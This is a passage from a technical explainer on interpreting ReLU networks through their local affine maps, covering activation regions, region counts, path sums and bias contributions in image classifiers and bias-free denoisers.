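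Adding the extra unit brings the nearest boundary closer to (2, 1). At that point the unit's value is 2 and its slopes are (3, −1), with length √10, so its boundary is 2/√10 ≈ 0.63 away. In some directions there is no boundary. For example, the same map holds however far we increase x₁ from (2, 1).

In a large network, most units don't contribute a wall to a given region, because the other inequalities already fix whether those units are on or off. Gaines and Bi prove that regions of a fully connected network with d inputs have at most 2d walls on average, however many units the network has. This bound doesn't give the number or sizes of the regions in a trained network, which determine how useful any one map is.

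### Other piecewise linear parts

The same construction works for any activation made of straight pieces. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of zero, so that constant replaces the zeros in the mask. With a constant of 0.1, the toy network's local matrix at (0, 2) becomes 0.2·(1, −1) + (1, 1) = (1.2, 0.8), and the output becomes 0.6. If the activation is the absolute value, the mask contains 1 and −1.

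Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small patch of an image, uses a selection matrix instead of a diagonal one. If a patch contains 3 and 7, the corresponding row is (0, 1), which picks out the 7. The map changes when two numbers tie for the largest. A maxout unit computes several affine functions and returns the largest value, so its map for a given input has the weights and bias of the function that produced that value. Average pooling is already linear and has the same matrix for every input.

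Convolutions are the large sparse matrices described earlier, and batch normalisation with fixed averages is affine, so neither adds boundaries between regions. A smooth activation has no straight pieces, so dividing a network that contains one into affine regions is at best an approximation.

Residual connections fit too. If each block computes x + ReLU(Wx), two blocks have the local matrix

(I + D₂W₂)(I + D₁W₁) = I + D₁W₁ + D₂W₂ + D₂W₂D₁W₁.

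This is the path expansion of a linear residual network with masks inserted. It is exact because the masks come from the complete input. In the earlier example of ReLU(1 − 3), the total is negative, so the mask is 0 for both contributions and they add up to zero. But the terms depend on each other, since removing the −3 would turn the unit on and change the contribution of the 1 from 0 to 1.

### Networks as splines

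A spline is a function made by joining simple pieces, and statisticians and engineers have long used splines to approximate complicated curves. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, an expanded version of their conference paper *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning*, describe neural networks in these terms. Their basic object is the max-affine spline,

s(x) = max over r of (a_r·x + β_r),

which evaluates several affine functions and returns the largest. ReLU is the case with two functions, 0 and x. As *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains, we don't need to know which region x is in, because taking the maximum selects the right function automatically. The slopes and constants therefore determine the regions, whereas someone who fits an ordinary spline has to choose the regions as well.

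Each layer of a ReLU, leaky ReLU, maxout or max-pooling network consists of max-affine splines, one for each output, and the network is a composition of such layers. The toy network happens to be a single max-affine spline:

f(x) = max(0, 2x₁ − 2x₂, x₁ + x₂ − 1, 3x₁ − x₂ − 1).

These are the four maps in the table, and the correct map for any input is the one that gives the largest value there. At (2, 1), the maps give 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the network outputs 4.

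This works because the toy network's output weights are positive. A maximum of affine functions is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two points on it. A negative output weight can make the network nonconvex by turning a ReLU upside down. If we change the second output weight to −1, the network returns 0 at (2, 1), but the largest of its four affine functions there is 2. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that a network is a single max-affine spline if all its layers after the first have nonnegative weights and nondecreasing activation functions. Other networks are still piecewise affine, but a single maximum may not describe them.

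One remedy is to use minimums as well. Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, call the result a lattice representation. If a = x₁ − x₂ and b = x₁ + x₂ − 1, the altered toy network computes

max(min(0, −b), min(2a, 2a − b)),

which correctly gives 0 at (2, 1). This form can be translated into logical formulas, and methods for proving that a network always behaves within certain limits make use of it.

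The spline formulation is still used, for example as mathematical background in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026). At any one input, it gives the same affine map as the masks. Its main advantages are that it treats ReLU, maxout and pooling as one kind of operation and connects networks to existing results on approximation.

### Networks as sums over paths

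If we multiply out the local matrix, each entry is a sum over the paths from one input to one output. A path contributes the product of the weights along it if all its units are on, and zero otherwise. Biases add paths that start from a constant input of 1.

In the toy network, x₁ reaches the output through the first unit with weight 1·2 = 2 and through the second with weight 1·1 = 1. The corresponding weights for x₂ are −2 and 1, and the second unit's bias contributes −1. At (2, 1), every path is active and the output is (2 + 1)·2 + (−2 + 1)·1 − 1 = 4. At (0, 2), only the paths through the second unit are active, and the output is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1.

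This form separates the weights from the switching. The path-lifting is the vector of weight products, one for each path, and does not depend on x. *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network* (2026) defines it for any ReLU network whose connections contain no loops. The path activations, each 0 or 1, stay constant within a region, so the network is piecewise affine, as *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) notes. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) extends both definitions to networks with max-pooling.

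Path products also remove an ambiguity in the weights. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves every path product and the network's output unchanged. But a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 10 outputs has 7.84 billion paths, not counting those from biases. Multiplying the masked matrices sums the path products for each input-output pair without listing the paths.

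The path sum gives each input a share of the output, and these shares add up exactly within each region, but an input's share can depend on the values of the other inputs. At (2, 1), the toy network's output is 4 and x₁ contributes 3·2 = 6. At (2, 3), the output is still 4 and x₁ is still 2, but the first unit is off and x₁ contributes only 2. A truly linear function is easy to explain because each input's share is independent of the others.

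### Finding the map for one input

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) turned the construction into a method called OpenBox. It runs an input through the network, records the state of every hidden unit, and computes the corresponding matrix and bias. In a classifier, a softmax then turns the resulting scores into probabilities without changing which class ranks highest, so within a region the network acts as an ordinary linear classifier.

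OpenBox also computes the inequalities that define the region and discards the redundant ones. The coefficients of the remaining inequalities show which input features keep the input inside its region. The local matrix explains the output only once the region is given, and these inequalities at least partly explain why the network used that matrix and not another.

The computation is small. For a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 8 and 2 units, and two outputs, finding the activation pattern takes 6,288 multiplications and computing the maps takes another 15,700. To describe a network's behaviour on a dataset, OpenBox repeats this for each example and stores a map for each new pattern. Chu and colleagues trained a network with 22 hidden units on 20,000 points in the plane. The data produced 266 of the roughly 4.2 million conceivable patterns.

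One test compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. It used 600 images from each of two pairs of clothing classes, ankle boots and bags, and coats and pullovers. OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly, as the algebra guarantees, so the comparison mostly measures LIME's error. LIME's models deviated from the network's predictions, especially on coats and pullovers, and sometimes gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

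The second comparison was of consistency. For about half the images, OpenBox gave the same explanation, up to scaling, for an image and its nearest neighbour in the sample. LIME was much less consistent. But these networks had only ten hidden units each, and their training images fell into 78 regions for one network and 23 for the other. In a network with far more regions, neighbouring images would share a region less often, and the method doesn't guarantee that adjacent regions have similar maps.

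Kim and colleagues make a related assumption in their work on biased training labels: they expect inputs with similar activation patterns to have similar local matrices. To find training examples whose labels may have affected a particular prediction, they partly rely on counting the hidden units that are in the same state for the training example and the input being predicted. The assumption is reasonable as a rough guide for this search but less safe as a general rule, since switching a single unit with large incoming and outgoing weights can change the matrix a great deal.

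### Listing every region

Translating the whole network means finding every region, including those that contain no data. Preto and Finger give a recursive algorithm for networks whose inputs lie between 0 and 1 and whose outputs are clipped to the same range. It starts with the full range of inputs and works through the layers. At each layer, it tries every combination of units being on or off, adds the inequalities for each combination and works out the affine functions that the layer computes. At the last layer, it also considers whether an output is clipped to 0, clipped to 1 or in between. It returns a list of regions, each with its own affine function.

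Without shortcuts, a network with N hidden units and one output produces 3·2^N entries, or about 3.4 quadrillion for 50 units. Most describe empty regions because their inequalities contradict one another. In one of Preto and Finger's examples, the first layer computes (4/3)x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂ + 1/2 before its ReLUs. The first unit can be on while the second is off only if x₁ is greater than 1.5, which is outside the permitted range.

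Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can detect such contradictions quickly. The algorithm then discards that combination and everything that would follow from it in later layers. It also skips the on/off choice for any unit whose boundary does not cross the set of permitted inputs.

With these shortcuts, Preto and Finger translated 1,100 randomly generated networks with at most 50 hidden units. The largest list had 1,852 regions and came from a network with five hidden layers of ten units. Networks with ten layers of five units, also 50 in total, had at most 228 regions. Preto and Finger attribute the difference to the width of the layers, but their wider networks also had ten inputs instead of five, and extra inputs alone can increase the number of regions. All but one of the lists could be converted directly into the lattice form, and splitting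 some regions further would fix the exception.

Exact translation has been practical for networks with a few dozen units, but it is expected to have trouble with real networks, which are often much larger. Computing the map for a single input remains feasible in networks far larger than those translated exactly.

AffineLens reduces the work by listing only the regions inside a chosen bounded part of the input space. It starts from one point, finds the region that contains it, and crosses each wall in turn until no new regions appear, repeating the search for each layer. It also handles convolutions, pooling and residual connections. But in the worst case, subdividing one region with a layer of n units takes a number of linear programs that grows as n^(d+1), where d is the number of inputs. Ignoring constant factors, a layer of 100 units would need about a million programs with two inputs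 and 10²² with ten.

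## How many regions a network has and how large they are

Listing the affine map for each region would describe a ReLU network completely, but trained networks have too many regions to list, even though they have far fewer than they could in theory. Most inputs also lie very close to a region boundary, so the map for one input does not hold for a wide range of similar inputs.

### One layer

A single hidden layer of ReLUs divides the input space along one hyperplane per unit, so counting its regions is a classical problem in geometry. With two inputs, the hyperplanes are lines. The first line divides the plane in two, and the second crosses it to make four regions, as in the toy network. A third line crosses the other two at two points, which cut it into three pieces. Each piece splits one region in two, making seven regions. Some arrangements give fewer regions, such as three parallel lines,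 which make only four.

In general, m hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional space into at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

regions, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from m. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) credits this formula to Zaslavsky and applies it to a deep network one layer at a time. For three lines in the plane it gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. A layer of 64 units can make 2,081 regions with two inputs and about 8.3 million with five. If there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum is 2^m, and every combination of units being on or off can occur.

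In a deep network, how much a later layer can divide a region depends on the number of dimensions that the earlier layers' outputs span within it. This number can't exceed the number of units that are on, so later layers can't divide a region much if few units are on there.

### What depth allows

A deep network can have many more regions than a shallow one with the same number of units, because its layers can fold the input space. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) explains that a ReLU layer can map several parts of the input space to the same set of outputs. Any boundary that a later layer creates within that set then appears in each of those parts.

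The one-input function t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying t twice gives two peaks made of four straight pieces, and applying it ten times gives 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1. Ten layers of two units each can compute this, whereas a single layer with the same 20 units can produce at most 21 pieces.

Montúfar and colleagues extended the folding argument to more inputs in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014). Suppose a network has d inputs and L hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L, none narrower than d. For some choice of weights, it has at least

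⌊n₁/d⌋^d · … · ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋^d · [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, d)]

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, gives a proof. With two inputs and four layers of eight units, the bound is 16·16·16·37 = 151,552. A single layer with the same 32 units has at most 529 regions. The bound grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width.

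These figures describe the best possible weights. With all its weights set to zero, the same network has one region.

### Typical networks

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, studied random weights to find out where ordinary networks fall between these extremes. They added a little random noise to the weights and biases of a network built to fold its input into a sawtooth, much like the example above, which destroyed much of the sawtooth. They also proved that in a randomly initialised network, the average number of regions along a line segment is roughly proportional to the segment's length times the number of units, so arranging the same units in more layers doesn't multiply the regions.

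Along a line segment in input space, each unit in a ReLU network with the usual random weights adds a roughly constant number of regions on average, whichever layer it is in. A unit adds a boundary only where its value before the ReLU crosses zero. That value changes at a moderate rate along the segment, so it can't cross zero many times over a short distance.

The proof covers random weights, so Hanin and Rolnick tested trained networks by experiment. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on 784-pixel MNIST images to a test accuracy of 95–98% and counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training image. At the start of training, the number of regions was very close to the number of hidden units. It dipped slightly early on, then recovered, and stayed close to the number of units for all 20 passes through the data. On a two-dimensional slice through three of the images,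 a network with three layers of 64 units had on the order of 192² (about 37,000) regions.

A network can have few regions along a line and still have a vast number overall. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) summarises a second paper by Hanin and Rolnick, which bounds the expected total for a network with N units and d inputs. If N is greater than d, the total grows no faster than (TN)^d/d!, where T depends on the network's parameters. Otherwise the bound is 2^N, which is no better than the worst case. The MNIST network above has fewer units than inputs, so the 2^N bound applies to it. With 10,000 units, 784 inputs and T set to 1, the formula gives about 10¹²⁰⁰ regions, which is a tiny fraction of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ but still far too many to list.

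### Counting regions exactly

*Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts regions along a line segment, which is the exact method that needs the least computation. The first layer's pre-activations are affine along the whole segment, so it is easy to find where each one crosses zero and cut the segment there. Each later layer then cuts the resulting pieces in the same way. A layer of n ReLUs can cut a piece into at most n + 1, so three layers of 64 units can produce no more than 65³ = 274,625 pieces. The trained networks in the paper produced far fewer pieces than their limits allow.

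Qi and colleagues also trained networks with three hidden layers to reproduce one-input functions with a known number of straight pieces. A function with 16 pieces requires at least five hidden units by their theorem, but training succeeded reliably only with 144. With 24 pieces, training never succeeded, even with 192 units, so a network's theoretical capacity is a poor guide to what it will learn.

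Two-dimensional slices show more of the structure. SplineCam, a 2023 tool, computes and draws the regions on such a slice, but it misses every region that the slice doesn't pass through. Testing random inputs instead is unreliable because it tends to miss small regions, and this problem gets rapidly worse as the input dimension increases.

AffineLens, which finds regions by crossing their boundaries one at a time, can count every region in a box if there are only a few inputs. Wei and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units on random data and counted the regions in the box where every input is between −1 and 1. The middle column gives the maximum number of regions from the hyperplane formula.

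| Inputs | Maximum | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,081 | 742 |
| 3 | 43,745 | 15,800 |
| 4 | 679,121 | 188,312 |
| 5 | 8,303,633 | 2,149,855 |

These networks had between a quarter and just over a third of the maximum number of regions, so the large gap between theory and practice comes mainly from depth. With four inputs and 16 units per layer, two layers gave 11,937 regions, three gave 58,589 and four gave 163,502. Wei and colleagues take such figures as evidence that depth greatly increases what a network can express, but their deeper networks also had more units in total. If the count grew as the fourth power of the number of units, as Hanin and Rolnick's scaling suggests for four inputs, it would have risen by factors of 5.1 and 3.2, close to the actual 4.9 and 2.8. Other networks followed this rule less closely. With three inputs and 32 units per layer, the third layer multiplied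 the count by 7.8 and the fourth by only 1.07.

A network with four residual connections had 21,263 regions after training, compared with 7,026 for the same network without them.

Qi and colleagues cite proofs that counting regions is computationally intractable in general, even for shallow networks, so better software is unlikely to extend exact counting to image classifiers.

### Harder tasks, fewer regions

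Qi and colleagues tested whether a network uses more regions for a harder task, using a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. The training data were random points with random labels, so the network had to memorise each label, and more points made the task harder. The table shows the average number of regions over five runs, after different numbers of passes through the data (epochs).

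| Training points | Before training | After 10,000 epochs | After 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 68 | 41 |

The number of regions was highest with 500 points and collapsed with more, which Qi and colleagues call "expressivity saturation". With 10,000 points, the network failed to form a useful boundary between the classes. It has only about 2,300 weights and biases, so it probably could not memorise that many random labels. Its best alternative would be to give almost the same probabilities everywhere, which requires very few regions.

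The number of weight updates doesn't explain the collapse, even though larger datasets involve more updates per epoch. The network trained on 200 points had 2,436 regions after 350,000 updates (50,000 epochs), while the one trained on 10,000 points had only 44 after 313,000 updates (1,000 epochs).

The size of the effect depends on the training method. With 5,000 points and 10,000 epochs, replacing the Adam optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent left 962 regions instead of 452. Qi and colleagues still class this as a collapse, though 962 is not far below the usual starting count. The effect was also milder with three inputs. The count started at about 12,657 and after 100 epochs had fallen to 12,209 with 10,000 points and to 6,163 with 100,000.

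A low count therefore doesn't mean we have a simple explanation of what the network has learned. The network with 41 regions would be the easiest in the table to write down, but it learned almost nothing. A high count can also mislead, since two neighbouring regions may have almost identical maps. Qi and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Gamba and colleagues argue that the density of regions may not capture how nonlinear a large modern network effectively is.

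### Regions as units of meaning

If neighbouring regions often have similar maps, we might be able to interpret them in groups, as Black, Sharkey and colleagues propose in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. They call regions "polytopes".

The argument starts from the problems with other ways of describing a network. Individual neurons often respond to unrelated things; one in InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Directions in activation space usually have clearer meanings, but a layer may represent more concepts than it has dimensions. The directions then overlap, and the network needs its ReLUs to suppress the interference between them.

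The effect of a direction also depends on the scale of the activations. In a network with no activation functions or biases, doubling the activations in one layer would double every class score and leave the prediction unchanged. But when Black and colleagues scaled up InceptionV1's activations for a picture of a cougar, the prediction changed to cheetah. A direction therefore keeps its meaning only within some range. They hoped to find this range using regions, since the later layers act as a single affine map within each region. They propose assigning meaning to groups of nearby regions with similar maps, and they measure the distance between two regions by counting the units that are on in one and off in the other.

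If regions are the right units for interpreting a network, small areas of activation space should each have a single meaning. Black and colleagues grouped similar activation vectors from InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2, and most groups had one meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Grouping GPT-2 activations by their on/off patterns alone also produced groups with a single meaning, including one that contained "http" and "https" and another that contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials. But GPT-2 has a smooth activation function, so an on/off pattern doesn't determine an exact affine map. They also found directions in GPT-2 whose meanings were largely consistent across many patterns. This weakens the case for regions, because a direction that means the same thing everywhere can be interpreted without specifying a region.

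They also predicted that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes. To test this in InceptionV1, they counted the units whose state differed between two images and divided that count by the distance between the images' activation vectors. The density was higher between classes than within them. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew in later layers. An untrained network showed no such difference.

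A third prediction mostly failed. When an activation vector was scaled up or down, the predicted class should have changed at scales where region boundaries were dense. The boundaries were densest about halfway between the original vector and zero, but many class changes happened at large scales, where boundaries were sparse. Regions seem to mark the lower end of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning, but not the upper end.

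The biggest practical difficulty is the number of regions. The input to one late layer of InceptionV1 has 40,768 dimensions, and its boundaries were so dense that a map of a two-dimensional slice didn't show differences between classes. An on/off pattern uniquely identifies each region, but a string of thousands of ones and zeros doesn't explain anything. Grouping the patterns shortens the list, but it loses the exactness that made regions attractive and doesn't break the network into features that we can understand one at a time. Black and colleagues write that they are "not sure" whether the gains outweigh the drawbacks.

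The polytope lens does not appear to have become a standard method since. Hundreds of papers a year now discuss the linear representation hypothesis, which concerns directions rather than regions. The 2026 papers on AffineLens and expressivity saturation do count and draw regions, but they don't try to assign meanings to them.

### How far a local matrix reaches

To someone using the linear map at a particular input, the distance to the nearest region boundary matters more than the total number of regions. Hanin and Rolnick measured this distance for 10,000 random points with the same average pixel value and spread as MNIST. Throughout training, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of hidden units. They got similar results with real training and test images.

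With 192 units, this is a distance of 0.002 to 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, that equals changing one pixel by half a grey level to two grey levels out of 255. Two handwritten digits normally differ by far more, so the map for one image is unlikely to be exact for another. However, the distance varied by orders of magnitude between points, so computing it for each input is better than relying on the average. It is also measured along the shortest path to the nearest wall. With 784 inputs, a given wall is typically dozens of times further away in a random direction.

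Training can enlarge the regions around the data. Jaakkola, in *Interpretability and functional transparency*, presents a method that he, Guang-He Lee and David Alvarez-Melis developed for this purpose. As before, the distance to a unit's boundary is |z|/‖∇z‖, the size of its value before the ReLU over the length of its gradient. The method therefore adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

λ · average of [‖∇z‖² + C·max(0, 1 − |z|)],

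where λ and C are constants. The second term pushes each |z| up to at least 1, and the first makes the gradient smaller, so both move the boundary away. Simply multiplying a unit's weights and bias by ten would satisfy the second term without moving the boundary, but the first term would then be a hundred times larger.

Penalising only the nearest boundary would give the network too little to learn from, so the method averages the penalties over all units or over a chosen percentage with the largest penalties. Computing every unit's gradient takes a lot of computation. For a network with D inputs, the method freezes the ReLUs in their current states and runs D + 1 vectors through the resulting affine network. One vector is all zeros, and each of the others has a single coordinate set to 1 and the rest set to 0. Subtracting the results for the zero vector from the other results gives the gradients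 of all the units. For larger networks, the method estimates the penalty from randomly chosen input coordinates.

λ sets the balance between the penalty and accuracy. If λ is too large, the loss is lowest when every hidden unit has a constant value of at least 1 or at most −1. The network would then have a single region and a perfectly reliable local matrix, but it would give the same output for every input.

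A local map may still be a good approximation beyond the nearest wall. Because the network's output is continuous, the error starts at zero at the wall and grows with distance past it. In the toy network, the map for (2, 1) gives 2.9 at (2, 2.1), just past the wall, where the true output is 3.1. At (2, 3), it gives 2 and the true output is 4. In a large network, the path between two similar inputs may cross hundreds of walls, and the resulting errors may add up or cancel out. The local matrix and its bias are exact within the computed distance to the nearest wall, but beyond it they give only an estimate, which we need to check by running the network.

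## What the local matrix shows in image and biology models

A ReLU network's output is its local matrix times the input, plus a local bias. If the network has no biases, the matrix alone gives the output, and its rows and singular vectors fully describe what the network does to that input. For this reason, researchers have built image denoisers and gene-expression models without biases. In ordinary image classifiers, the biases contribute most of the score and the matrix looks like noise.

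### Euler's theorem

A function f is homogeneous of degree k if f(cx) = cᵏ·f(x) for every positive number c. Euler's theorem says that the Jacobian of such a function, multiplied by the input, gives k times the output:

J(x)x = k·f(x).

Differentiating both sides of f(cx) = cᵏ·f(x) with respect to c gives J(cx)x = k·cᵏ⁻¹·f(x), and setting c to 1 gives the theorem. The function x² has degree 2, which is why multiplying its derivative by x gave twice its value.

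ReLU has degree 1, because multiplying a number by a positive constant doesn't change its sign. Multiplication by a weight matrix also has degree 1, as does any chain of degree-1 functions. A ReLU network without biases therefore satisfies J(x)x = f(x), as Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. Without its bias, the toy network computes 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂). At (2, 1) the output is 5, the Jacobian is (3, −1), and 3·2 − 1·1 = 5. Doubling the input to (4, 2) leaves the Jacobian unchanged and doubles the output to 10.

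This also follows from the formula for the local bias, since every term in it contains a bias. The theorem also shows that, in a bias-free network, brightening or dimming an image by scaling its pixel values never switches a unit. The local matrix therefore stays exact however much we scale the image, even if a tiny change in another direction would make it wrong.

The theorem also applies to functions with no linear pieces. For example, the length of a vector has degree 1, and its gradient at x is the unit vector along x. The dot product of this gradient with x is the length of x, but the gradient changes direction whenever x does. So J(x)x = f(x) does not by itself mean that the same matrix works for nearby inputs.

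### What the biases add

Most networks do have biases. Multiplying the input and all the biases by c multiplies the output by c, so Euler's theorem holds for the input and the biases taken together:

f(x) = Σ_j x_j·∂f/∂x_j + Σ_i b_i·∂f/∂b_i.

Srinivas and Fleuret call this the full-gradient representation. The second sum divides the local bias among the network's units. Each unit's share is its bias multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with that bias. For the toy network, these shares are the same as those from the sum over paths.

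The bias terms can't be dropped. For any x above 1, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has output 1 and derivative 0, so the output is attributed entirely to the outer bias and not to x. Srinivas and Fleuret prove more generally that if a method gives each input one score, and the scores depend only on the affine map of the current region, then the scores and the input aren't always enough to recover the output. An affine function of D inputs has D + 1 constants, but the method produces only D scores.

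Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a line from a reference input. Its scores always add up to the full change in output, so they have to vary within a region. In Srinivas and Fleuret's example, the function is 3x₁ + x₂ wherever both inputs exceed 1. With the origin as the reference, x₁ scores higher than x₂ at (4, 4), by 10 to 6, but lower at (1.5, 1.5), by 2.5 to 3.5.

Some biases are easy to overlook. The stored averages in batch normalisation act as biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret found that they are often much larger than the explicit ones. Replacing a smooth activation with its tangent line also adds a bias, equal to the line's value at zero input. At an input of 2, for example, Swish has a value of 1.76 and a slope of 1.09, so the bias is −0.42. Including these biases makes the representation exact for smooth activations too.

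In a convolutional layer, each channel's bias contributes at every position, so its contributions form a picture. The FullGrad method takes the absolute values of these pictures, rescales them, enlarges them to the input's size and adds them into one heat map. FullGrad did better than several older methods in Srinivas and Fleuret's tests, but its heat map no longer adds up to the output.

### Replaying a network as a linear system

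Navarrete Michelini and colleagues measured how much biases matter in practice. Their tool, LinearScope, runs two images through a network together. Each nonlinear unit processes the first image normally and applies the resulting mask to the second, so the second image passes through the first image's affine map. As in the method Jaakkola presents, an image of zeros gives the local bias, and an image with a single pixel set to 1 gives the bias plus one column of the matrix. Automatic differentiation gives the rows, and repeated multiplication finds the largest singular values and their vectors without building the whole matrix. LinearScope also avoids storing the activations, which would take more than 4,000 gigabytes for one large network.

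They used LinearScope on six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives the share of the score that came from biases, averaged over 100 images.

| Classifier | Share from biases |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.1% |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 84.3% |
| VGG-19 | 85.5% |
| Inception v3 | 91.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 95.0% |

ResNet-152 is more accurate than SqueezeNet and VGG-19 but relies less on biases than either. This is an exception to the claim by Navarrete Michelini and colleagues that more accurate networks rely more on biases.

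When the biases contribute a large share of the score, J(x)x, the part we can divide among pixels, is a small part of it. The classifier still uses the image, because the image determines which units are on and so which biases reach the output.

The share also depends on which input we count as zero. If we measure the toy network's inputs from (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), the point (2, 1) becomes (1, 0). The matrix then contributes 3 instead of 5, and the bias becomes 1 instead of −1, but the output stays the same. So the percentages in the table partly reflect how people scale pixel values before giving them to a classifier.

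In VGG-19, most of the bias contributions came from the first two layers and the three layers before the fully connected ones. With batch normalisation, they came mainly from just before the fully connected layers.

To measure what each pixel contributes, Navarrete Michelini and colleagues used the transposes of the local matrices to carry the bias contributions back to the input, then added them to the pixels' own contributions. For a single class, positive and negative values were next to each other almost everywhere. They then assigned each pixel to the class it contributed to most. The pixels assigned to the winning class were mostly on the object. In a picture of strawberries, the pixels assigned to the runner-up, apple, formed red and green shapes a little like apples.

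They conclude that classifiers work by letting each pixel vote independently. This goes too far, because the network adds up scores rather than counting votes, and each pixel's contribution depends on the whole image, which determines the masks.

The matrices were much easier to interpret in networks that output images. EDSR, which enlarges an image to four times its width and height, had only a small local bias. Its leading singular vectors paired a small patch of fine ripples in the input with a recognisable piece of the output, such as an eye or a nose, whereas classical enlargement methods use waves that cover the whole image. A simpler four-layer network gave worse results on a picture of a zebra, and its singular vectors didn't correspond to clear parts of the animal.

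The rows were informative for CycleGAN, which converts images from one style to another. When it turned a photograph into a Japanese print, every output pixel combined nearby pixels with pixels from the same area of the photograph, which would help keep the texture consistent. When it turned photographs of buildings into labelled diagrams, single pixels at corners and edges produced whole window boxes. Either strategy would be hard to discover from inputs and outputs alone. However, CycleGAN contains instance normalisation, so these matrices are exact only for the image they came from.

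### Denoisers without biases

If biases contribute little to a network that outputs images, it may be possible to remove them. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) removed them from denoisers in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*. A blind denoiser takes a photograph with random noise added to every pixel and estimates the clean photograph without being given the strength of the noise.

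Mohan and colleagues found that in ordinary denoisers the local bias was small at the noise levels used in training, so most of the output came from the matrix. At higher noise levels the bias grew rapidly and the denoising became poor. They then removed every additive constant, including those in batch normalisation, from four architectures. The bias-free versions did as well as the originals within the training range and far better outside it. One network, trained on noise with a standard deviation of at most 10 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255), still worked well at 90.

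Homogeneity helps to explain this. For a bias-free network, f(y) = 9·f(y/9). If y has noise of 90, then y/9 has noise of 10, a level used in training, but the underlying photograph has only a ninth of its original contrast. A network that handles low-contrast photographs at the noise levels used in training will therefore also handle much stronger noise. Mohan and colleagues don't claim a complete explanation, because their results show that biases prevent the generalisation but not exactly how the network achieves it without them. Removing biases did not help with amounts of blur outside the training range.

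In a denoiser without biases, each output pixel is a weighted sum of the noisy pixels, and the weights are one row of the local matrix. The rows that Mohan and colleagues examined summed to one, so each computed a local average, although some weights were negative. The weights spread widely in smooth areas, stayed on one side of nearby edges, and covered a larger area when the noise was stronger. The Wiener filter, the classical method, also averages over larger areas as noise increases, but it uses the same weights everywhere and so blurs edges. The denoisers had learned something close to the edge-preserving filters that engineers designed by hand after the Wiener filter.

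To see how the rows act together, Mohan and colleagues computed the matrix's SVD for ten images of 1,600 pixels each. Most singular values were close to zero, and the input and output directions for the larger ones were nearly the same. The matrix therefore acts roughly like a projection, which keeps the part of the image that lies in a small set of directions and discards the rest. The directions it kept looked like features of the photograph, and the discarded ones had no visible structure.

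The sum of a matrix's squared singular values, d, measures how many directions the matrix keeps. It equals the stable rank if the largest singular value is 1. The clean photograph lay almost entirely within the top d directions, and d fell roughly in proportion to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Nearly all the directions kept at stronger noise were also kept at weaker noise.

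These observations predict how accurate the denoiser is. Let A be the local matrix, x the clean image and n the noise. The error is A(x + n) − x, which is approximately An because A hardly changes x. The average squared length of An is σ²d. Because d is proportional to 1/σ, the squared error is proportional to σ, so doubling σ doubles the squared error, whereas a projection onto fixed directions would quadruple it. This matches the measured performance, although the derivation treats A as fixed and A depends on the noise.

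Mohan and colleagues warn that their interpretations are "very local" because the matrix changes with the activation pattern. The patterns they found across images and noise levels are more useful than any single matrix.

Bias-free denoisers are still in use. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) applies the idea to a newer convolutional design. Apart from one older blind network, the denoisers it compares against are 15 to 39 times larger than its own or need information about the noise level. Larger networks with attention currently lead the rankings, according to the paper.

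### What the best matrix would be

Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time with a trained denoiser, so we can also learn about image generation from the local matrices of denoisers. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) studied these matrices in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*.

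Their analysis starts from the best possible denoiser, which returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy image y, weighted by their probability. Its Jacobian is

J(y) = Cov[x | y]/σ²,

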